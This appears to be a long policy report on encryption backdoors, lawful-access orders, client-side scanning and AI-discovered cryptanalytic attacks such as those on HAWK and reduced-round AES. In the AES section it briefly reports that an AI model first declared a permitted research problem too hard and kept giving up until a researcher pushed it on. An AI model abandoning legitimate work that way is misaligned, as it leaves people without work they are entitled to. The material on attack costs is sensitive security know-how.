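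Juniper's own Q protected customers only if nobody knew the matching secret number, and the company has never explained how it generated Q. In 2012 intruders broke into Juniper's systems and replaced Q with a point of their own. They also replaced the expected result of a self-test that would have exposed the change. Anyone who knew the secret number for the new Q could record a customer's VPN traffic and decrypt it without access to the firewall. Juniper distributed the altered software in official updates until December 2015, when it found and announced the change.

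According to Bloomberg, Juniper's investigators blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Telephone companies and US military agencies used the firewalls, but nobody has publicly identified a victim. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q but kept the generator, which the company agreed to remove only after further publicity.

Intruders who can edit a company's source code can do harm in any product, and the intruders at Juniper also added a master password. But a reviewer could find the password in the code, and using it left a small record. The new Q, by contrast, looked like any other point, and its output passed every test. The intruders needed to change only a few constants because Juniper's engineers had already built everything else the attack required.

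Checkoway and colleagues compare the change to replacing the key in an escrow system. Most critics of escrow had worried that someone would steal the government's key, but these intruders substituted their own. The researchers argue that anyone who proposes a new system for lawful access should have to show that it cannot be subverted in the same way. The case does not prove that the NSA could read Juniper's traffic before 2012, because it is not publicly known whether anyone had the secret number for the original Q. The agency told Senator Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the case, but later said it could not find it.

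### What the NSA did to DES

The NSA's influence on DES aroused similar suspicions in the 1970s. It strengthened the cipher's inner tables but shortened its key. DES repeatedly passes data through eight of these tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables, and critics feared that the tables hid a shortcut for breaking the cipher.

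The explanation came after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. If some differences come out more often than they should, the attacker can use the statistics to work out parts of the key. The attack needs about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen blocks of text to break DES, which is hardly practical. Biham and Shamir found that most other tables would have made the cipher much weaker.

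In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Since IBM's researchers had found the attack themselves, it is unclear how much credit the agency deserves.

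According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and the final length was a compromise. The agency's positions on the tables and the key make sense together, because a flaw in the tables would have helped any clever mathematician, including a Soviet one, while a short key helped only rich attackers. The key length was public, so buyers could judge the risk for themselves, which users of Dual_EC_DRBG could not do.

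### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

The exposure of Dual_EC_DRBG cast doubt on other numbers the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now protect much of the web. Dual_EC_DRBG's points lie on one of them, P-256. The NSA had provided a 20-byte "seed" for each curve. Anyone could check that hashing the seed gave the curve's parameters, but nobody outside the agency knew where the seeds came from.

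Hashing prevents a designer from choosing a curve directly, but they can still try huge numbers of seeds until one produces a curve with a weakness that only they know about. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how a designer with about 2^70 seeds to choose from might have done this. In the usual, more innocent story, the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the exact words.

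Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced in October that the company's AI model had worked out where the seeds came from. Somebody had generated them with an ordinary random number function, found on many computers, that was started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with a short program. The seed for P-256, for example, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

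This makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves the NSA so few seeds to choose from. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million (2^26) seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed. That gives about 2^30 possibilities, or roughly a billion, which is too few for the method that Bernstein and Lange described. To find a weak curve among them, the NSA would have needed a weakness that affected about one curve in a billion, and public researchers would have had to miss it for more than 25 years.

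The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Owen (2026) writes in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that the origin of most of the curves' starting points is also unknown. The finding does not show that elliptic curves are safe in general, because a fast attack on the underlying mathematics would work on honestly chosen curves too.

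Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the old suspicion of the curves reasonable, given what the NSA did with Dual_EC_DRBG. But the suspicion also undermined confidence in sound cryptography, which the NSA could have avoided by publishing its method in 2000.

### Trusting the NSA's advice in 2026

It took outsiders about 15 years to learn why DES's tables looked as they did, seven to see strong evidence of sabotage in Dual_EC_DRBG, and 26 to learn where the published seeds came from. Until then the three cases looked much alike, because each involved unexplained numbers that the NSA would not discuss. The agency's reputation is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular piece of its advice is sound, and it is more useful to ask what outsiders can check.

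The agency's 2 December 2026 advice to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography does well on this test. Academic and industry cryptographers designed ML-KEM, the main new standard for agreeing on keys, and it won a years-long open competition. It has no equivalent of Q, because each new key comes with its own randomly generated public numbers. Eight technology companies, including Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the guidance the day it appeared.

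The advice is also meant for the government's own classified systems, which is some reassurance, because an agency that knew of a mathematical flaw in the new standards would be exposing American secrets to any rival who found it. But the same reasoning would have made Dual_EC_DRBG look safe, since the Pentagon wanted that generator in its own equipment too. An agency may accept a weakness in its own systems if it believes nobody else has the secret number needed to exploit it.

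Combining the new methods with older ones, as CIRG advises, gives users further protection. In 2025 Bernstein accused the NSA of pushing internet standards bodies to allow ML-KEM to be used on its own. There may be good engineering reasons for that, such as simplicity, but after Dual_EC_DRBG people have reason not to take the agency's word for them.

Outsiders cannot check how urgent the move is because, as *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out, neither the government nor the AI companies have said which algorithms are affected. Many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, yet it has been the most useful source of technical information. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government instead. NIST is the natural choice, but Dual_EC_DRBG damaged its reputation too, because NIST published that standard with critical numbers it had accepted from the NSA without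 knowing their origin.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies reported. Nobody without access to classified information can answer. If the NSA did know, its advice to replace the old methods would still be right, but it should have come sooner.

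## Orders that make companies provide access

Unlike an agency that has planted a flaw in a standard, police usually need a company's help, because their evidence is on the company's network or servers or inside a phone it designed. Since the 1990s, several democracies have let officials issue technical capability orders, which legally require a company to build or keep the means to give them access to data. These laws are public, but the orders are often secret.

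The effect on other customers depends on what the company has to change. Officials have asked for four things:

| Demand | What the company changes | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept point | Its network equipment | A copy of a suspect's calls and data, unreadable if the suspect encrypted them |
| Unlocking software | The software on a seized phone | The data stored on that phone |
| Hidden participant | The list of devices that receive a chat | New messages in that chat |
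| Client-side scanning | The app or operating system on every user's device | Reports of content that matches a list or looks suspicious to a program |

### CALEA and the phone network

In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out wiretap orders. Until then, police had often tapped a phone by attaching equipment to its wire, which did not work for mobile phones and could miss forwarded calls. Under CALEA, police take the court order to the phone company, an employee enters the suspect's number, and the network sends police a copy of each call. The law requires an employee to activate each tap, so police cannot start one on their own.

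Congress wrote an exception for encryption into CALEA, and that exception is still law. A phone company has to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) points out that the act also leaves out "information services", which include electronic messaging. Regulators extended CALEA to broadband providers in 2005. Police can therefore get a copy of everything a suspect sends over a home connection, but they cannot read the WhatsApp messages in it.

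Intruders can also use equipment built for wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005, somebody secretly switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. Investigators never proved in court who did it.

### Salt Typhoon

The best evidence on whether unauthorised people can get into access systems comes from Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group that broke into American phone companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that the hackers had copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. *The New York Times* reported that the group had a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. China could use such a list to work out which of its spies the FBI had identified.

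The hackers therefore reached information about wiretaps, but there is no public evidence that they started their own. Officials told the newspaper they did not believe the group had listened to the calls the Justice Department was monitoring. The hackers probably did not break in through the intercept systems. An August 2025 advisory from agencies in 13 countries describes how Salt Typhoon and related hackers entered networks through known flaws in routers and similar equipment.

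The wiretap records were worth more to a foreign intelligence service than most of the phone companies' other data, and the companies held them because the law required them to handle wiretaps. A defender of CALEA can fairly say that the companies' general security failed and the hackers also stole ordinary call records, which companies would hold without any wiretap law, but an access system has to run inside companies like these.

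In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission responded to the security failure by ruling that CALEA required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership, and said it preferred to work with the companies.

The break-in also led officials to recommend the kind of encryption that police complain about. In December 2024 CISA told senior officials and politicians to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications". The advice was sound, because end-to-end encryption protects a message even when a hostile government controls the network. The FBI also recommended encrypted messaging that month, but asked for its preferred "responsibly managed" kind, which would still expose messages to a hacker inside the messaging company.

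### Apple and the FBI

CALEA does not help police get into a locked phone. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them had used for work. Repeated wrong passcodes made the wait between attempts longer, and a tenth might erase the phone's data.

On 16 February 2016 a magistrate ordered Apple to write software for that phone. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. The software had to do three things:

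- stop the phone from erasing its data
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, so that nobody had to type them
- remove the delays that the operating system added between attempts

The phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to test a passcode, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes and all six-digit ones in 22 hours. Finding a random ten-character passcode of lower-case letters and digits could have taken nine million years. The software would therefore have removed the protection for weak passcodes but would not have broken strong encryption.

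The FBI could not do this itself, because an iPhone accepts an operating system only if Apple has signed it. The order let Apple lock the software to that one phone and keep it on Apple's premises. Apple replied that other police forces would soon want the same, which was realistic, since Manhattan's district attorney alone had 175 locked iPhones waiting to be unlocked. Apple also said that a tool it had to recreate or store for regular use would be hard to keep safe.

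No appeals court has decided whether the All Writs Act covers such an order. Later that month a magistrate in New York refused a similar request, partly because Congress had considered imposing such duties on companies and had not done so. In March the FBI dropped the California case after paying an outside group to unlock the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the price was $900,000. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked all of its own specialists for a solution before going to court. The same software would achieve less today, because newer iPhones enforce the delays in a separate processor.

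### A hidden participant in the chat

Software that unlocks phones works only if investigators have the phone itself. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, suggested a way to read a suspect's messages remotely without changing the encryption.

Suppose Ana writes to Ben on an end-to-end encrypted app. Ana's phone fetches the public keys of Ben's devices, perhaps a phone and a laptop, from the company's directory and encrypts a copy of the message for each. The company runs the directory, so it can add a third key that belongs to the police. Ana's phone then encrypts a copy for the police too. Apps often notify users when somebody joins a chat or adds a device, so the company would also have to suppress that notice.

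Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to phone lines. It is narrower than key escrow in that police receive only the messages sent after the company adds their key. In an open letter in May 2019, 47 companies, civil society groups and security experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected that users could no longer trust an app to tell them who was in a conversation. The code for hiding a participant would also have to be in every user's app, where a hacker or a dishonest employee might turn it on.

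The proposal has become harder to carry out since 2023, when WhatsApp and Apple introduced key transparency. Under this system, a company publishes a tamper-evident log of its users' keys, and phones can check the company's key directory against it. A company that added a police key would have to include it in the log, where the suspect's phone might detect it, or show different logs to different people and risk being caught. A government that wanted hidden participants would probably also have to weaken these checks, which protect users from hackers who get into the directory.

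### The case for narrow orders

Phone makers and app companies can already change the software on billions of devices overnight. Officials therefore argue that the power critics fear exists whether or not police may use it. A court order would direct the company to use that power on one suspect. The company would keep its signing key, police would hold no master key, and a judge would have to approve each use. This arrangement is arguably more accountable than police hacking, which depends on undisclosed flaws.

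Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that, after a tribunal ruled against it in November 2026, the British government repeated the familiar comparison with searching a home and objected to leaving such decisions to company boards.

The best-known technical reply is *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by 15 experts, including all 11 who wrote the 1997 report on key recovery. It repeated that report's warnings about forward secrecy and stores of valuable keys. It added that access would undermine authenticated encryption, which uses the same key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An official who got the key could therefore forge messages as well as read them. The paper also warned that access features add complexity, which makes engineering mistakes more likely.

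Governments have had more difficulty with another of the paper's questions. If a British judge can order an American company to open a phone, what should the company do when a Chinese or Saudi judge sends the same order? If it refuses because it distrusts the court, it is judging governments, which is what the officials objected to.

The comparison with software updates is weaker than it looks. A company signs a few dozen updates a year, with many people watching, and sends every customer the same file, which outsiders can examine. It would have to sign access software for thousands of cases, often quickly, and outsiders would never see it. If customers suspected that an update might be a police tool, some would stop installing them, and their phones would become easier to hack.

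*Keys Under Doormats* is more convincing against access to everybody's messages than against an order like the one in San Bernardino. Somebody who stole the software that order required would have had a program that worked on only one phone, which the FBI had. The risk grows if there are more orders, if the software can be used remotely, or if companies must keep the capability ready.

### Australia's ban on "systemic weakness"

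Australia's Assistance and Access Act of December 2018 lets agencies ask a company for help or order it to give help that it can already provide. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can also issue a technical capability notice that makes the company build something new. No notice may require a "systemic weakness", which the act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology, excluding weaknesses that a company introduces only into a suspect's device.

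The definition works well for unlocking software that runs on one phone. It is less clear for adding a hidden participant, because the company would have to change everybody's app but would use the change against one person. The act also forbids weaknesses that would put other people's data at risk. A company could cite that rule when refusing, but it might have to argue in secret because disclosing a notice is generally a crime.

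No judge has to approve a capability notice, although police need a separate warrant to read the messages. In 2020 the government's independent reviewer of security laws, James Renwick, recommended that an independent body headed by a retired judge approve compulsory notices. The early annual reports on police use recorded no capability notices, but they do not cover the intelligence agencies. In 2024 the head of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, said he might have to start using the compulsory powers. Castro lists the act among the powers that allied governments were still using to press technology companies in December 2026.

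### Britain's notices to Apple

Apple normally keeps keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can restore a backup for a customer who forgets a password or hand one over to police who have a warrant. In 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that stores the keys only on the customer's devices. The British government objected. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice if a judicial commissioner approves it, and the company that receives the notice may not disclose it.

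*The Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Britain had sent Apple such a notice, covering users worldwide. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain that month and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. After months of American pressure, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.

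The tribunal's three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), write that the first claim ended because circumstances had changed and that Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November they ruled that the government had given Apple a notice and could no longer refuse to confirm it. According to Martin, they found that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they could not learn elsewhere. In a letter to the tribunal, two members of the US Congress complained about the secrecy, saying that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

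The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple, the government and the campaign groups that brought a related claim hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents are still secret. On 21 November, users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has long used to help police. If so, the demand is modest in one sense, because Apple could read almost everyone's backups until 2022. But it also denies millions of people protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's servers. Apple cannot offer that protection to British customers and exclude only the suspects, so the notice affects all of its customers in Britain.

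### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada is close to adopting similar powers. Bill C-22 would let officials require service providers to build and keep technical capabilities for lawful access. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June 2026, after a day in which detailed committee review was limited to 30 minutes, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026). The Senate passed an amended version by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December, so the bill went back to the Commons and is not yet law.

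The Canadian government says that Bill C-22 requires no backdoors, because providers may refuse a demand that would create a "systemic vulnerability". anoni.net's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) contrasts this with the view of a researcher at the Citizen Lab, a digital security group in Toronto, who argued that AI-driven attacks had changed so much since June that Canada should not leave weaknesses in its communications systems. A Senate committee tightened the definition of systemic vulnerability. Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) reports that the committee also added a rule that every obligation be necessary and proportionate. The government opposed that rule.

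On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to prevent the part of the bill on technical capabilities from ever being used to force a provider to decrypt information or weaken its encryption. The Senate rejected it by 49 votes to 13. Senator Tony Dean had argued that the amendment would erode police powers and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When asked how it could do the first if it was unnecessary, he said he believed both were possible.

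Dean's position is more reasonable than it sounds, because Woo's wording would also have protected encryption for which the provider holds the key, and so would have limited what police could obtain. But senators who wanted to leave end-to-end encryption alone could have proposed a narrower amendment that protected only that. Without one, Canadians have to rely on the definition of systemic vulnerability.

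Supporters said the decryption clause copied CALEA's and asked why Canada should demand less of Apple or Signal than the United States does. Geist answers that CALEA does not apply to messaging services. Signal told committees of both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

### Scanning messages on the device

Client-side scanning checks content on users' devices without first identifying a suspect, unlike intercept points, unlocking software and hidden participants. That is why it appeals to child protection agencies and worries privacy advocates.

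The simplest version looks for known images. Child protection organisations keep databases of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of abuse pictures that their staff have verified. An offender could defeat an ordinary hash by cropping the picture, so scanners usually use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses it. The user's phone computes a picture's hash before the app encrypts the picture, compares the hash with those in the database and reports any match.

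Apple designed a careful version of this scanning in 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud. It used only hashes that child protection groups in at least two countries had supplied, and Apple would have learned nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing program from ordinary iPhones and made two different images with the same hash. This alone would not have gotten an innocent person reported, because Apple planned a second check on its servers, but it showed how easily outsiders could study the scanner. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

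*Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by 14 security researchers, including many from the *Keys Under Doormats* group, argued more broadly that scanning everyone's device without suspicion is bulk interception, even if the messages stay encrypted in transit. Users cannot see which images a list of hashes represents, so a government could add political images to it without changing the software. Offenders can also test their pictures against a scanner on their own phones until one gets through.

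These objections are strongest against scanning for new material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, says matching known images is effective and protects privacy, and its error rates can be very low. Detecting new images or grooming requires a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a picture or conversation is to be abusive. Suppose an app carries a billion pictures a day and 10,000 of them show abuse. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000 would report 9,000 real cases and about a million false ones. Fewer than one report in 100 would be right, and people would have to look through private family photos to find the real cases.

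### The EU's negotiations

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to detect abuse material, a plan critics call "Chat Control". While negotiations continued, a temporary law let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) describes the methods as hashes for images and videos, and classifiers and AI for text. The temporary law lapsed on 3 April 2026, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

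In July the EU restored voluntary scanning until April 2028. The new rules exclude end-to-end encrypted services at Parliament's insistence, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

The permanent law is still in dispute, though by late November negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from it too. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), drawing on a leaked German cable, reports that at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval.

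The exclusion may not last. Ireland, which chairs the talks among governments, has proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, an article about civil society groups' warnings. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. If so, a company could legally scan without being ordered to, whether by choice or under political pressure. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, a post by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December.

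### AI assistants that read messages

The scanner Apple proposed in 2021 would have required new software on each phone. Many phones now contain programs that examine private messages for other reasons. Apple's Communication Safety feature, for example, checks pictures on children's iPhones for nudity and blurs them. It runs on the phone, and Apple does not learn the result. An order could require Apple to make the feature report to the police, which is a much smaller change than building a scanner. In 2016 Apple argued that the FBI's request would take up to ten employees as long as four weeks. Companies will find it harder to argue that an order is too burdensome when most of the software already exists.

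AI assistants go further, because they read text in order to summarise a chat, draft a reply or find an address that a friend sent last month. Where the assistant does this work determines what an order can reach:

- If it runs on the phone, the messages stay there, and officials would need the company to change the assistant so that it copies or reports them.
- If it sends messages to the company's ordinary servers, the company may hold readable copies, and a warrant for stored data may be enough.
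- If it uses servers that the company has designed so that its own staff cannot read the data, as Apple and WhatsApp do for some AI features, officials would have to order a change to that design.

The encryption between Ana and Ben stays intact in all three cases. Ana's settings can expose both of them, and Ben may not know that she uses an assistant. Stored conversations with the assistant are even easier to obtain. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted for months.

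Scanning with a list of hashes finds only pictures that somebody has already catalogued, while a language model can look for any subject that an official describes in a sentence, such as plans for a strike. Changing the target would take a new instruction rather than a new database. This makes the warning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* about expanding lists more serious. It also makes false reports more likely, because a model can mistake a joke or a quotation for a threat.

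American courts have considered at least one case in which the government eavesdropped through a device meant to help its owner. In the early 2000s the FBI listened to conversations inside a car through its built-in emergency assistance system. A federal appeals court ruled against the bureau in 2003 because the eavesdropping stopped the system from working normally, so the driver could not have relied on it in an emergency. An AI assistant could report on its owner and still work normally, so that reasoning would give its maker little protection against a similar order. CALEA would probably not support such an order because it excludes information services. Australia's act is much broader and expressly covers companies that develop or update software for use with online services.

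## How AI changes the cost of breaking codes

Governments order companies to provide access largely because breaking good encryption costs too much. It requires discovering an attack and then running it on a target. Discovering an attack on a well-designed system used to take a few experts years of work. In 2026, AI models found several such attacks within days or weeks, although most of the published ones are still far too expensive to run.

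### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It was still experimental (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), but NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack.

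HAWK rotates a simple grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the rotated grid, and the private key is, in effect, the rotation. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker find the rotation. (A square has a symmetry of this general sort, since it looks the same after a quarter turn.) They did not know whether anyone could find a suitable one in HAWK's grid. Mythos Preview found one and used it to shorten the search for the private key.

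Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dropped the main idea as infeasible, but a second showed how to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing, less than many companies pay a cryptographer for a year.

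Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's key strength, but it estimates that the exponents fall by only 28% to 41% across the three versions. Two of those estimates come from The Hacker News (2026).

| Version | Work before | Work after | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers published for others to attack, and the new method recovers its keys in a few hours. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK-512 no longer provides its intended level of security, equivalent to a 128-bit symmetric key. Doubling the key size would restore that strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. The attack does not work on ML-KEM, ML-DSA or the other signature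 candidates.

Human researchers have found worse flaws at a similar stage. In 2022, their attack broke SIKE, a candidate method for agreeing on encryption keys, in about an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack matters more as evidence that someone without specialist knowledge can now buy this kind of research.

### AES and the cost of checking

AI has made less progress against symmetric encryption. AES, the standard that replaced DES, scrambles data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key, and cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack of one type on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. To use that attack, someone would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks with the same key, which is billions of times more data than all the world's computers hold.

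The model took about a week to find this attack. It initially responded that the problem was too hard, and a researcher had to tell it several times to keep looking for something worth publishing. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then spent nearly a month checking the result, because nobody can run the attack to see if it works. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because researchers can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Checking therefore slows academic research more than it slows a thief, who only wants attacks that run.

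Mythos Preview also attacked LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on a version with 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds needed 2^86 operations, while the model's attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. It does not affect the full cipher.

Designers can make a symmetric cipher as irregular as they like, which makes it hard to analyze. A public-key system needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without the private key, and mathematicians know only a few ways to build one. Those methods rely on very regular structures, which give an attacker more to exploit.

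### The lattice papers

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which it had used unreleased Claude models to produce. The main result was the quantum attack that CIRG assessed, which works on structured lattices like those in NIST's standards but is impractical.

An example with invented numbers shows why cryptographers care about such a slow attack. Suppose the older attacks need 2^(n/2) operations and the new one needs n^(16 log n), with base-2 logarithms. At n = 256, the size the standards use, the older attacks need 2^128 operations and the new one 2^1024. At n = 8,192, the older attacks need 2^4096 and the new one only 2^2704. Nobody uses lattices that large, but if a mathematician could reduce the 16 in the formula to 1, the attack at n = 256 would need 2^64 operations.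 A key question for CIRG is whether improvements to the attack will make the standards easier to break.

In the papers, Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating patterns that make NIST's standards efficient, and some of its results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. But the company concluded that the findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", Matishak and Martin reported.

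An unsuccessful search is reassuring only if outsiders know how thorough it was. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

The lattice papers are separate from the discoveries behind the warnings of December 2026, about which little is public.

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its guidance, the NSA told operators to look for several older methods, including most elliptic curves, but did not say that any of them was broken.

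The next day NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that the statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers, so it reveals nothing about the secret findings. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report in The Register that British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

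Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Finding the same ones would suggest that a rival could soon find them too. Both companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret.

Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The schedule is more informative than their assurances, because they know what they found and a hurried migration is expensive. They may also want to set an example for customers and regulators.

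In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which protect a large share of web connections and private messages. The NSA's list of methods to look for includes both but leaves out RSA and the larger curve P-384. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies reported no advance in building quantum computers.

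Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the list might have looked the same without a new attack, because the agency's earlier guidance already called for P-384 or long RSA keys. Valsorda offers better evidence. The NSA accepted a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, although it had previously advised against such combinations. This sudden change of policy suggests that the agency wanted people to use whatever was available fastest.

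Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the government's encryption warnings. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

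Two accounts based on unnamed sources differ on how far encryption has been broken. VandeHei reported in Axios that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, cited a "reliable source" who said that P-256 was already broken, in the cryptographers' sense of being weaker than expected.

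Both accounts could be describing the same attack. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 operations. If someone found a method that needed 2^90, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a company that had not paid to run the attack could truthfully say it had cracked nothing. Axios's sources may instead have been describing unfinished mathematics, in which case one of the accounts is wrong.

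### What a saved bit is worth

An attack that saves *s* bits of work divides the number of steps by 2^*s*, because each bit stands for a doubling. The attack on HAWK-256 reduces the work from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The speed-up of 200 to 800 times for seven-round AES saves 8 to 10 bits.

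Reducing the work of an attack by 10 bits makes it 1,024 times cheaper. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, as Blaze and colleagues assumed in 1996, better hardware alone would take 15 years to cut the cost that much. Most encryption has enough margin to survive such a loss, since an attack that needed 2^128 operations would still need 2^118, which nobody can carry out. But a few designs deliberately set the cost of decryption so that a government can afford it only occasionally, and these have no margin to lose.

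### Decryption at a price

The best-known example is the 1996 export edition of Lotus Notes, an email and office program. Its messages had 64-bit keys, 24 bits longer than the usual export limit. Lotus got permission by encrypting 24 bits of each key with an NSA public key and attaching the result to the message. The NSA could recover those 24 bits and search for the other 40, while everyone else had to search for all 64. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but a Swedish newspaper reported in 1997 that members of parliament had been using the program without knowing about the arrangement.

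Adi Shamir, a co-discoverer of differential cryptanalysis, had proposed a similar idea in 1995, calling it partial key escrow. Escrow agents would hold only part of each key, leaving the government to search for the remaining 48 bits. Even a government that seized all the escrowed parts could not read everyone's messages all at once, because it would have to pay for a separate search for each key.

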